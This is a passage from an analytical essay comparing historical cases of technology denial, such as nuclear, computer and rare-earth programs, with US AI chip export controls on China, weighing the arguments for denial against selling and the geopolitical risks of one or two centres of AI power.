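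Despite their differences, the two patent studies both found more patenting upstream of the restricted technology. Liu and colleagues found more related patents among suppliers of the controlled goods. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in the fields that sanctioned fields draw on, and a decrease in the fields that build on sanctioned ones. One study traced invoices and the other patent citations, so they measured slightly different things. Both increases are consistent with the gains that Chinese chip toolmakers made under later controls.

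### What older trade disruptions add

Liu and colleagues point to two other cases in which an interruption of trade encouraged new technology. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász studied France during the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade disrupted trade with Britain, the leader in cotton spinning. She found that parts of the French Empire sheltered from British competition by the disruption adopted more mechanized spinning than parts that remained more exposed, with lasting effects on their industry.

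Her study is good evidence that temporary protection can help a new industry. The blockade kept out British yarn and gave French spinners customers, much as US controls did for Chinese toolmakers. But the French spinners were adopting machines that already worked in Britain, and the technology they had to match was advancing more slowly than chip technology does. A region could also overtake its neighbors without France as a whole catching up with Britain.

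In 2010 China, this time the supplier, cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in many high-tech products, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that the cuts encouraged alternative supplies, and that industries outside China that used a lot of rare earths innovated and exported more. As after the 2007 rule, buyers responded to the loss of an input by doing more research.

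But the buyers of rare earths were in a much better position than a firm on the Entity List. They included companies in rich countries with experienced laboratories, and they could still buy equipment from one another and hire foreign experts. Many countries also had the same problem at once, so a company that found a substitute could sell it widely. Russia's position after 2022 is closer to that of a listed firm, because many suppliers cut it off together. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, found that Russia's imports of sanctioned goods fell by 55%, but they did not study whether Russian firms innovated in response.

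## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Economists can compare thousands of Chinese firms, but there are few whole national programs to compare. The table lists fourteen and gives the number of years from the refusal to the first success, which may be a weapon, a working machine or a product on sale. Question marks show where the evidence is thin or the answer depends heavily on a definition.

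| Program | Who refused, and when | Help received | Began before the refusal? | Other suppliers? | Target | Years to first success | Distance from the frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | United States, 1946 | Shared wartime work on bomb design | Yes | No | Fixed | 6 | One generation of weapons |
| French hydrogen bomb | United States (computers), 1965 | Several American computers | Yes | Few (?) | Fixed | 3 | 16 years after the first US test |
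| French business computers | United States, 1965 | American designs under licence | No | Yes | Moving | 4 | One IBM generation by 1970 |
| Chinese atomic bomb | Soviet Union, 1959–60 | Training and a largely equipped enrichment plant | Yes | No | Fixed | 4–5 | 19 years after the first US test |
| Indian power reactors | Canada, 1974 | A working reactor of the same type | Yes | Few | Fixed | 6 | Unclear (?) |
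| Indian supercomputer | United States, 1987 | Little (?) | No | Yes, for processors | Moving | 4 | About 9 years |
| Indian rocket engine | Russia, 1993 | Little, though complete stages came later | Yes | No | Fixed | 20 | Unclear (?) |
| Pakistani bomb | France (plutonium plant), late 1970s | Stolen Dutch centrifuge designs | Yes | Yes | Fixed | About 12 (?) | Centrifuges worse than simpler foreign ones (?) |
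| Iranian centrifuges | Western suppliers, after 1979 | Little, though drawings and parts came later | No | Yes | Fixed | 18 (?) | Unclear (?) |
| Libyan centrifuges | Several suppliers (?) | Little, though parts came later | Unclear (?) | Yes | Fixed | Never | No working plant |
| Soviet mainframes | CoCom, during the Cold War | IBM documentation | Yes (?) | Some | Moving | 4, from the decision to copy IBM | 7–8 years |
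| Chinese supercomputers | United States, 2015 | Intel processors | Yes | Some | Moving | 1 | World's fastest in 2016 |
| Huawei's phone chips | United States, 2020 | TSMC's manufacturing, and foreign machines at SMIC | Yes | For machines only | Moving | 3 | 5–6 years in 2026 (?) |
| Chinese AI accelerators | United States, 2022 | Nvidia chips, Taiwanese dies, Korean memory | Yes | Smuggling and renting | Moving | Already on sale | About 4 years, and under 4% of Nvidia's output |

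The Pakistani figure follows Hymans, who dates the project's success to 18 years after it began in 1972. The Iranian figure covers only the time until the first working centrifuge.

Ten of the fourteen programs were already under way when the supplier refused, so the refusal cannot have started them. Of the other three with a clear date, the French computer plan had several causes, and Iran began about six years after the refusal. Only India's supercomputer program seems to have begun because of a refusal.

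### Help from people and help in boxes

Nearly all these states received some foreign help, so the table can't show how a state would manage without any. It does suggest that the kind of help mattered. Britain and China had people who had worked alongside foreign specialists, and India had a working reactor to copy. All three succeeded within about six years. Pakistan, Iran and Libya relied on stolen drawings or bought parts, and either took at least a decade or failed.

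China's chipmakers also benefited from experienced people. According to the security website War on the Rocks, SMIC moved from 14-nanometer to 7-nanometer chips in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung, and was making 7-nanometer chips by 2021. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had previously worked at TSMC. India's supercomputer is the main exception. Its builders had little direct foreign training, but they could buy their processors.

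Hymans thinks that peaceful nuclear help can slow a badly governed state's bomb project, because it gives the best scientists contacts abroad and a way to leave. His main example is Yugoslavia. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers of his book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), was not persuaded. Fuhrmann counted ten poorly institutionalized states that had sought the bomb and could think of no other that fitted the Yugoslav pattern. India had clearly benefited from foreign help. Fuhrmann had written a book arguing that such help spreads weapons, but his objection is fair, because a single country is not enough to support a general rule.

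### A large home market and public money

Public money is close to a necessary condition, since a government paid for almost every program in the table. For the same reason, it does not help distinguish the successes from failures such as Libya, which had plenty of money.

The home market matters more for chips than for bombs, which have only one customer, the state. Goswami expects China's huge market to support its chipmakers in a way most earlier excluded states could not match. The Soviet case suggests that size alone is not enough, because captive customers there did little to improve the country's computers, whereas Chinese phone buyers could refuse a bad Huawei phone.

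Officials can weaken that discipline in China too. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused. It suggests that the controls may have led state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons, though it calls the evidence weak.

Iran's drone industry shows what a state can build without a large market. ORF Middle East credits domestic skills and oil revenue for drones that cost about $20,000 to $50,000 each. But Iran also obtained essential chips for them through middlemen in other countries. Like India's supercomputer builders, Iranian engineers assembled a new product from parts that others made.

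### Fixed and moving targets

Programs with fixed targets did not reach their first success sooner than programs with moving targets. All five moving-target programs with a dated first success had something working within four years, while four of the eight fixed-target programs took more than ten years or failed.

The comparison makes the computer and chip programs look better than they were, because a machine could count as a success even if it was years out of date, and because the programs could buy important components or equipment abroad. After the first success, only the Chinese supercomputer was at the frontier, which shows the difference between fixed and moving targets.

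A state's first bomb changes its strategic position even if the design is twenty years old, because the bomb can destroy a city and an opponent has to allow for that possibility in a crisis. China's bomb remained dangerous even as American bombs improved. An arsenal takes longer to build, and Britain still had only ten bombs three years after its first test.

A single working chip is of almost no use to a state. Companies buy AI accelerators by the thousand to get a certain amount of computing power, and they compare the cost with what their competitors pay. The manufacturer therefore has to keep improving the chip, make it in large numbers and sell it at a price customers can afford.

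- **Improvement:** Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, the one before. A rival that took three years to match Blackwell would find customers comparing its chip with Rubin.
- **Volume:** CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 accelerators in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Its share of Nvidia's computing output would still fall from 5% to 4% and then to 2%. Even if Huawei's chips did not improve at all, that implies about a twelvefold rise in Nvidia's output in two years. CFR wants to keep the controls, but its assumption for 2025 was twice the highest public estimate, so it was not understating Huawei's production.
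- **Cost:** Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 processors, draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. A buyer with cheap electricity may accept that, but it has to pay the difference every hour the system runs.

Production volume depends on the scarcest component. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could produce 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that even making millions of Ascend dies would take no more than a third of that capacity. If so, Huawei's main shortage is memory, which a better processor factory would not fix.

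Goswami argues that stable technologies, such as nuclear ones, can be denied for longer because fast-changing technologies spread within a few years. This is compatible with the idea that rapid change favors the supplier, because a supplier may keep its lead even if it cannot withhold a particular chip for long. In 1991, the United States could not keep 1982 supercomputer performance from India, because ordinary processors could be combined to match it, but by then the most advanced computers were faster still.

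Complexity is a separate obstacle. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, point out that Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas modern China struggled to make its jet fighters rival American ones. They argue that weapons have become more complex and therefore harder to imitate, even with global trade and computer espionage. India's rocket engine fits their argument, because ISRO needed twenty years to develop it even though the technology it was trying to match did not change.

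### Which routes are closed

States that had no alternative to building a technology themselves did not always build it quickly. Britain and China had no other way to get a bomb, and each built one within about six years. India had no other way to get its rocket engine, but that program was not among the fastest. India built its supercomputer faster than Britain or China built a bomb, using processors bought from Britain.

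The cases fit a common pattern better when the finished product is considered separately from its inputs. A domestic manufacturer does best when its customers cannot import the finished product but the manufacturer can still import parts and machines. Huawei and SMIC were in roughly that position after 2020, when TSMC no longer made chips for Huawei but SMIC still had foreign machines.

American controls on AI chips have tended to create the opposite situation. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that governments have a reasonable chance of controlling chipmaking machines, which are heavy, made in small numbers and difficult to install. Chips are harder to control because they are small and made by the million. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an October 2026 indictment of a California server dealer accused of sending more than $300 million of servers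 to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Every smuggled server does work that Chinese chips might otherwise have done, while Chinese chipmakers still can't buy the best machines.

AI Frontiers argues that without American pressure, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and, with EUV machines, could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. The claim about delivery is well supported, because SMIC had ordered the machine. The claim about production assumes that SMIC would have bought many more and learned to use them well. Samsung and Intel have both had EUV machines for years and have not caught up with TSMC.

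### Can management explain the rest?

Libya's unopened boxes and China's bomb seem to show that good management decides the outcome. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* argues that both dictators weakened state institutions to protect their own power, which left them without the means to run a complicated program. A Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of Hymans's book contrasts such failures with China, where Nie Rongzhen had the freedom to manage the scientists well.

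Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer of the book, found that the Iraqi evidence fit its argument less well. Saddam Hussein left his nuclear scientists mostly alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. The scientists' own leader kept them from sharing information and insisted on an unproven component. Kampani also thought Mao's government had interfered in its bomb project more than Saddam's had. He asked why the same state succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons, and suggested that Hymans had paid too little attention to Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry.

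By Hymans's dates, the Soviet Union built a bomb in four years, faster than anyone except the United States, but it could not organize a competitive computer industry. India's space agency made a reliable engine with French help and then spent two decades on another. The quality of management therefore seems to depend more on the project than on the country. That makes it hard to use management to predict success, because researchers usually judge a project's management after they know whether it succeeded.

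Of the five conditions, useful earlier help has the best record, especially help from experienced people. Knowing whether the target is fixed helps little in predicting how soon a state will first succeed, but it helps a good deal in predicting how much that success will be worth. Money and a large market help only if someone can reject a bad product, and closed routes help only if the inputs remain available.

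### A warning followed by more supplies

A supplier that refuses some sales and allows others may give the excluded state a reason to build its own technology while helping it in the meantime. In the invented example from the first section, suppose a brief cut-off frightens the state into raising its domestic growth from 20% to 40% a year, and imports then resume.

| After five years | Usable capability | Independent capability |
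|---|---|---|
| Imports allowed, no scare | 371 | 25 |
| Imports resumed after a scare | 371 | 54 |
| Only half-strength imports allowed | 186 | 54 |
| Imports denied, 50% domestic growth | 76 | 76 |

A supplier may want the state to have less technology to use and to make less of it at home. For that supplier, resuming imports after a scare is clearly worse than never causing the scare. It is not clearly worse than full denial, which leaves the state with much less to use but more that it makes itself. Half-strength imports fall between resumed imports and full denial.

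The example depends on domestic makers finding customers even when better imports are on sale. That did not happen in France, where the 1966 compromise let most buyers have American computers and they kept buying them, or in the Soviet Union when Washington relaxed its controls for about ten years from 1969. India got a smaller Cray and also built its own machine, but it returned to foreign supercomputers when it could.

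China in 2025 and 2026 fits the theory better because Beijing itself kept customers with domestic suppliers after the H20 ban. According to IDC figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), shipments of graphics processors, the type Nvidia sells, fell by 26% in the first half of 2026. Shipments of other accelerators rose by almost 80%, and four Chinese companies supplied 95% of them.

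Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's changes of direction "the worst of both worlds", but its main concern is the uncertainty for American allies. As a judgement about China, the phrase probably fits the H20 reversal, which gave Beijing warning without denying it much. It would be too strong for partial denial in general, because most governments in these cases did not block imports that a supplier was still offering.

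### The states missing from the table

Fourteen programs are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and most have no example. The programs are also not independent, since nine of the fourteen belong to China, India or France. Knowing how a program ended can also bias the judgment of whether its help was useful or its management poor.

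The larger problem, which Miller raised about sanctions, is that the table leaves out governments that decided not to try because they had been refused. The Soviet Union, for example, reportedly turned down an Egyptian request for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and Egypt is not on Hymans's list of states that made a dedicated effort to build a bomb.

The United Arab Emirates is a more recent example. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how Washington extended its chip restrictions beyond China to places where it feared buyers might pass chips on. The Emirates, one of those places, bargained for permission to import American accelerators instead of trying to replace them. A 2025 rule, which Washington later dropped, would have given only 18 close allies preferential access. Most countries outside that group could not have built an alternative to Nvidia, even if a refusal angered them.

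## Whether the time gained is worth a more independent rival: the dispute over AI chips

Supporters and opponents of AI chip controls mostly agree that the controls leave China with less computing power today and give Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own chips. They disagree about which effect matters more. The answer depends largely on how soon AI might become capable enough to shift the balance of power between states, which nobody knows.

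### The case for denial

For years the United States tried only to stay some way ahead of China in chips, and it relaxed its export limits as the technology improved. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country should instead keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* recounts. The United States imposed its broad chip export controls the next month.

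Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known arguments for such a lead in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected that within a few years AI systems would be better than almost all people at almost everything, and that building them would take millions of chips. If China could not get that many, the United States and its allies might have the most powerful systems to themselves for a while. Because those systems could help design better ones, he thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want the chips, so it would benefit from the export controls he recommends.

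This argument can hold even if China eventually makes good chips. Beijing set up its chip fund eight years before the broad controls, and in 2026 it held back American chips that Washington was willing to license. Supporters of denial can therefore argue that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, and that selling it chips gives it computing power without doing much to keep it dependent.

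Chinese companies want the computing power. In November 2026, when Washington restricted their use of American chips in foreign data centers, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Lau would like a looser rule, but he also had reason to reassure investors that Tencent could cope, and he did not. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

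Supporters of export controls hope that a lead will give American developers time to make their systems safe before a Chinese competitor overtakes them, or strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. The controls can provide that time, but they do not ensure that developers use it to make their systems safer. American AI companies also compete with one another, and a company many months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival.

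### The case for selling

In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) argues that the controls were meant to preserve America's lead, so blocking individual chips is not enough for them to succeed. Five years earlier, he writes, Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology and wrote their software for Nvidia's chips. Uncertainty about future supplies pushed them toward Huawei. Customers who leave American suppliers now help fund a competitor's research, and programmers who learn the competitor's software make it more useful to others. Castro accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects, but says "delays are not the same as strategic success". He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

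Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He writes that much of China's computing power sits unused, but a few months later Chinese companies were short of it. He also notes that Chinese agencies oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington allows it. That supports his claim that denial changed Beijing's plans, but it also limits what his own policy could achieve, because Washington can't make Beijing accept dependence on American chips.

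The argument about leverage has a similar limit. A supplier can threaten to stop selling only while it is selling, so refusing to sell gives up that threat. But a Chinese company that had bought 10,000 H200s would still have them after a cut-off, and would fall behind only as they wore out and better chips became available elsewhere. The threat would therefore be more useful in a long dispute than in a sudden crisis.

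Nvidia has the most direct financial interest in sales. Its co-founder Jensen Huang was the loudest advocate of exports to China, and the company once asked Washington to let it sell Blackwell chips there too, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. On 11 November 2026, directors accepted Huang's resignation amid reports about his personal relationships. Six days later, Nvidia announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. The board reinstated Huang on 22 November but continued to investigate whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026).

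Nvidia probably knows better than most officials what its Chinese customers would buy if they couldn't buy its chips, and its financial interest does not make its argument wrong. But Nvidia receives the money from each sale, while other people bear most of the risk if the chips help China's armed forces, so even an honest calculation of what is good for Nvidia would leave out that risk.

Huawei has the opposite interest, since American controls keep its strongest competitor out of the Chinese market. When its executives credit those controls for the company's success, they are also advertising its products and encouraging Beijing to keep buying them.

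### Five years or twenty

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect it to take that long because companies have to turn better models into products, people have to learn to use those products, and organizations have to change how they work. They think each step is slower where mistakes are dangerous. They also distrust policies that try to limit who can have powerful AI, because such limits are hard to enforce and leave everyone unprepared when they fail.

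If they are right, a two- or three-year delay would be a small part of a long process, and an independent Chinese chip industry would exist for most of it. The same delay could cover most of the period that matters if Amodei is right.

The invented example from the first section shows the effect of the choice of time horizon. The frontier again grows 30% a year, and the excluded state's domestic capability starts at a tenth of the frontier. The table gives that capability as a share of the frontier.

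| Policy and domestic growth | Capability measured | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports allowed, 20% | Usable | 100% | 100% |
| Imports allowed, 20% | Independent | 7% | 2% |
| Imports denied, 50% | Both | 20% | 100% |
| Imports denied, 40% | Both | 14% | 44% |
| Imports denied, 25% | Both | 8% | 5% |

(The table assumes that a state that catches up then keeps pace.)

Over five years, denial leaves the state with between 8% and 20% of the best technology instead of all of it, so the supplier hardly needs to know how denial affects domestic growth. Over twenty years, the result ranges from 5% to full equality. Denial isn't necessarily a mistake over the longer period, since with 25% growth it holds the state back even more after twenty years than after five. But the outcome then depends heavily on the growth rate under denial, which is very hard to estimate.

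Dependence also deepens with time. A state cut off from imports in year five would drop to 7% of the frontier, compared with 2% if it were cut off in year twenty. A supplier that expects a long contest therefore has good reason to want a dependent rival, if the rival will agree to remain one.

Nobody has to be certain about the speed of AI to choose a policy. Let *p* be the probability that the next few years are decisive, *G* the benefit of a delay if they are, and *C* the cost of a more independent rival if they are not. Denial is worthwhile when

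$$pG > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

If the benefit in the fast case were four times the cost in the slow case, a 20% chance of the fast case would be enough to justify denial. Someone who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right could therefore still support it. A person who expects rapid progress could also oppose denial if they thought smuggling and rented chips made the delay too short to matter, which would make *G* small.

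Washington could also deny chips for a few years and sell them later. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This would resemble the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. It would limit China's computing power in the years Amodei worries about, but by the time sales resumed, Chinese companies would have moved more of their software to domestic chips. Selling now has a different drawback, because Washington can't take the chips back if AI turns out to advance quickly.

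### What denial costs American companies

Nvidia's accounts do not support the claim that it needs Chinese sales to pay for its research, at least for now. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Its total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Even the whole Chinese AI chip market that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2030 would equal only about a seventh of Nvidia's annual revenue at that quarter's rate.

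The rule on foreign data centers could cost Nvidia more. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, while the company expected no effect because other customers were waiting for its chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The estimates are easier to reconcile if Jefferies was counting lost orders, since a lost order costs Nvidia little as long as another customer will buy the chip. If demand for AI chips fell, the rule would cost Nvidia much more.

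Andreas Schumacher's study for CSIS examined 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. He used their investor calls to identify which ones the 2019 listing of Huawei or the October 2022 controls had affected, then compared the companies' research spending in the two years before and after each measure. After the 2019 listing, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30%. After the 2022 controls, affected companies raised it by 68% and the others by 27%.

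This is good evidence that the controls did not cause a collapse in research, but poor evidence that they did no harm, because the companies affected in 2022 were the ones selling to AI data centers just as that market took off. Without the controls, their research might have grown faster. Schumacher acknowledges the influence of the AI boom. He also chose his companies from a stock index as of September 2024, so a company that had shrunk badly after losing Chinese customers might already have dropped out.

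A broader study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, covers American export controls in all industries since 1997. According to CSIS's summary, it found that affected companies' share prices fell relative to what investors would otherwise have expected, and that their bank borrowing, profits and employment declined. An ordinary supplier that loses a Chinese customer may not find a replacement, whereas Nvidia had other buyers waiting in 2026. American makers of chip factory equipment are probably in between, because they rely more on Chinese buyers than Nvidia does and those buyers are testing Chinese-made machines.

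### Retaliation through minerals

China can also withhold goods the United States needs. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, satellites and weapons. China makes 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and mines 36% of its antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths. Both governments shelved those measures in a truce.

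China restricted mineral exports in response to more than chip controls. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China imposed its April 2025 controls on seven rare earths amid tensions over Trump's tariffs. China would probably have used its minerals in the tariff dispute regardless of U.S. chip policy.

Despite the truce, rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their earlier level in November 2026, according to a CSIS estimate cited in CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

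China faces the same trade-off with minerals as the United States does with chips. Its cuts to rare-earth supplies in 2010 encouraged buyers to find alternatives, and American officials are again urging other countries to rely less on Chinese minerals. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so the threat of cutting buyers off is powerful in the meantime. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, that threat helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

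Beijing has been careful with the threat since then. It promised countermeasures against the November 2026 rule, but a week later it extended the suspension of its mineral ban until 27 January 2027. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate with friendlier American officials. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, thought Beijing would be more likely to retaliate over a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. If he is right, the controls that would most slow Chinese chipmakers are also the most likely to make Beijing withhold minerals from American manufacturers.

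### Huawei as a second supplier

Chinese accelerators would be a bigger commercial threat to American companies if other countries bought them too. According to The Straits Times, Huawei is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad and has explored Malaysia and Egypt as markets. In June, Patrick (2026) reported similar plans for Latin America in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

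By September Huawei had lowered its ambitions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's chairmen, said it could not make enough chips even for China and had no plan for a full international expansion, though it supplied limited amounts to a few countries with strong demand. But TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began renting Ascend 950 computing power to overseas customers on 30 November. Renting suits a company that is short of chips, because several customers can share the same machines.

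Huawei's large systems use so much power that Tom's Hardware expects them to struggle wherever buyers can get Nvidia or AMD products. Huawei's best prospects are therefore probably in countries that Washington restricts. A Malaysian company that cannot get American chips under the November rule could wait, rent from an exempt American operator, or try to buy from Huawei.

In late 2026 few such companies could have switched, because the shortages that limited Huawei at home also limited its exports. The danger Castro describes, of a rival technology spreading around the world, would become more serious if Chinese factories solved their memory and yield problems. Chinese AI models have spread much faster than Chinese chips. Castro reports that in the year after DeepSeek released R1, downloads of newly created Chinese models exceeded those of new models from any other country. But many users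 run them on Nvidia chips, so popular Chinese models do not necessarily create customers for Huawei.

### One centre of AI power or two

Amodei's main worry about China catching up is that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to gain military dominance. A second centre of AI development could also make accidents more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could develop AI faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that more teams, or more hostility between them, could increase the danger. Their model is simplified, so it shows how a race could become dangerous but does not measure the danger of the American-Chinese race. By the same reasoning, a large American lead would reduce the pressure to take risks, unless American companies pressured one another.

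A single source of powerful AI would also be dangerous, because the government that controlled it could dictate terms to every other country, including its allies, and a few companies could set the price. The United Arab Emirates has already had to bargain with Washington for AI chips. With a second supplier, such countries could refuse one side's conditions, even if the other side's products were worse.

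Trying to become the only centre might also provoke a conflict. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a rival about to achieve dominance through AI would have reason to sabotage the rival's project. If so, the closer a lead gets to the size Amodei hopes for, the less safe it is for the state that holds it.

A Chinese centre of AI development would mainly limit American power over other countries. It would do much less to protect Americans from their own government or AI companies, and it would not protect Chinese citizens at all. Each government could use the other's progress to justify secrecy and looser rules for its developers. A second centre probably makes the world more dangerous if the main risk is a system that nobody can control, since more developers have a chance to build one, but it may help if the main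 risk is one country coercing the rest.

A separate Chinese chip supply chain would also change the prospects for an agreement on AI. A few companies now supply most of the world's advanced accelerators, so governments could in principle count the chips and refuse licences to anyone who broke an agreed limit. Both would be harder if China had its own supply. But a China that still depended on foreign chips might refuse any limit that made its inferiority permanent, and Washington would have less reason to accept limits on itself.

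A capable state left out of an agreement can go ahead on its own, as China did with nuclear weapons. In 1959 Moscow said it was withholding the model bomb from China partly to protect talks on a test ban. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a limited ban in August 1963. China did not sign, and it tested its first bomb 14 months later.

The American and Chinese governments have at least started to talk about AI. Their leaders agreed earlier in 2026 to improve communication on its risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and in September Washington proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other. In November Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but said in an interview that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

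Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of safety talks had probably shrunk since allegations that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. She said Chinese officials saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Their confusion is understandable, because the Commerce Department said in its announcement of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump met Xi three days after the department filed the rule. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, so there is no public sign that either government was offering to trade chip sales for limits on AI.
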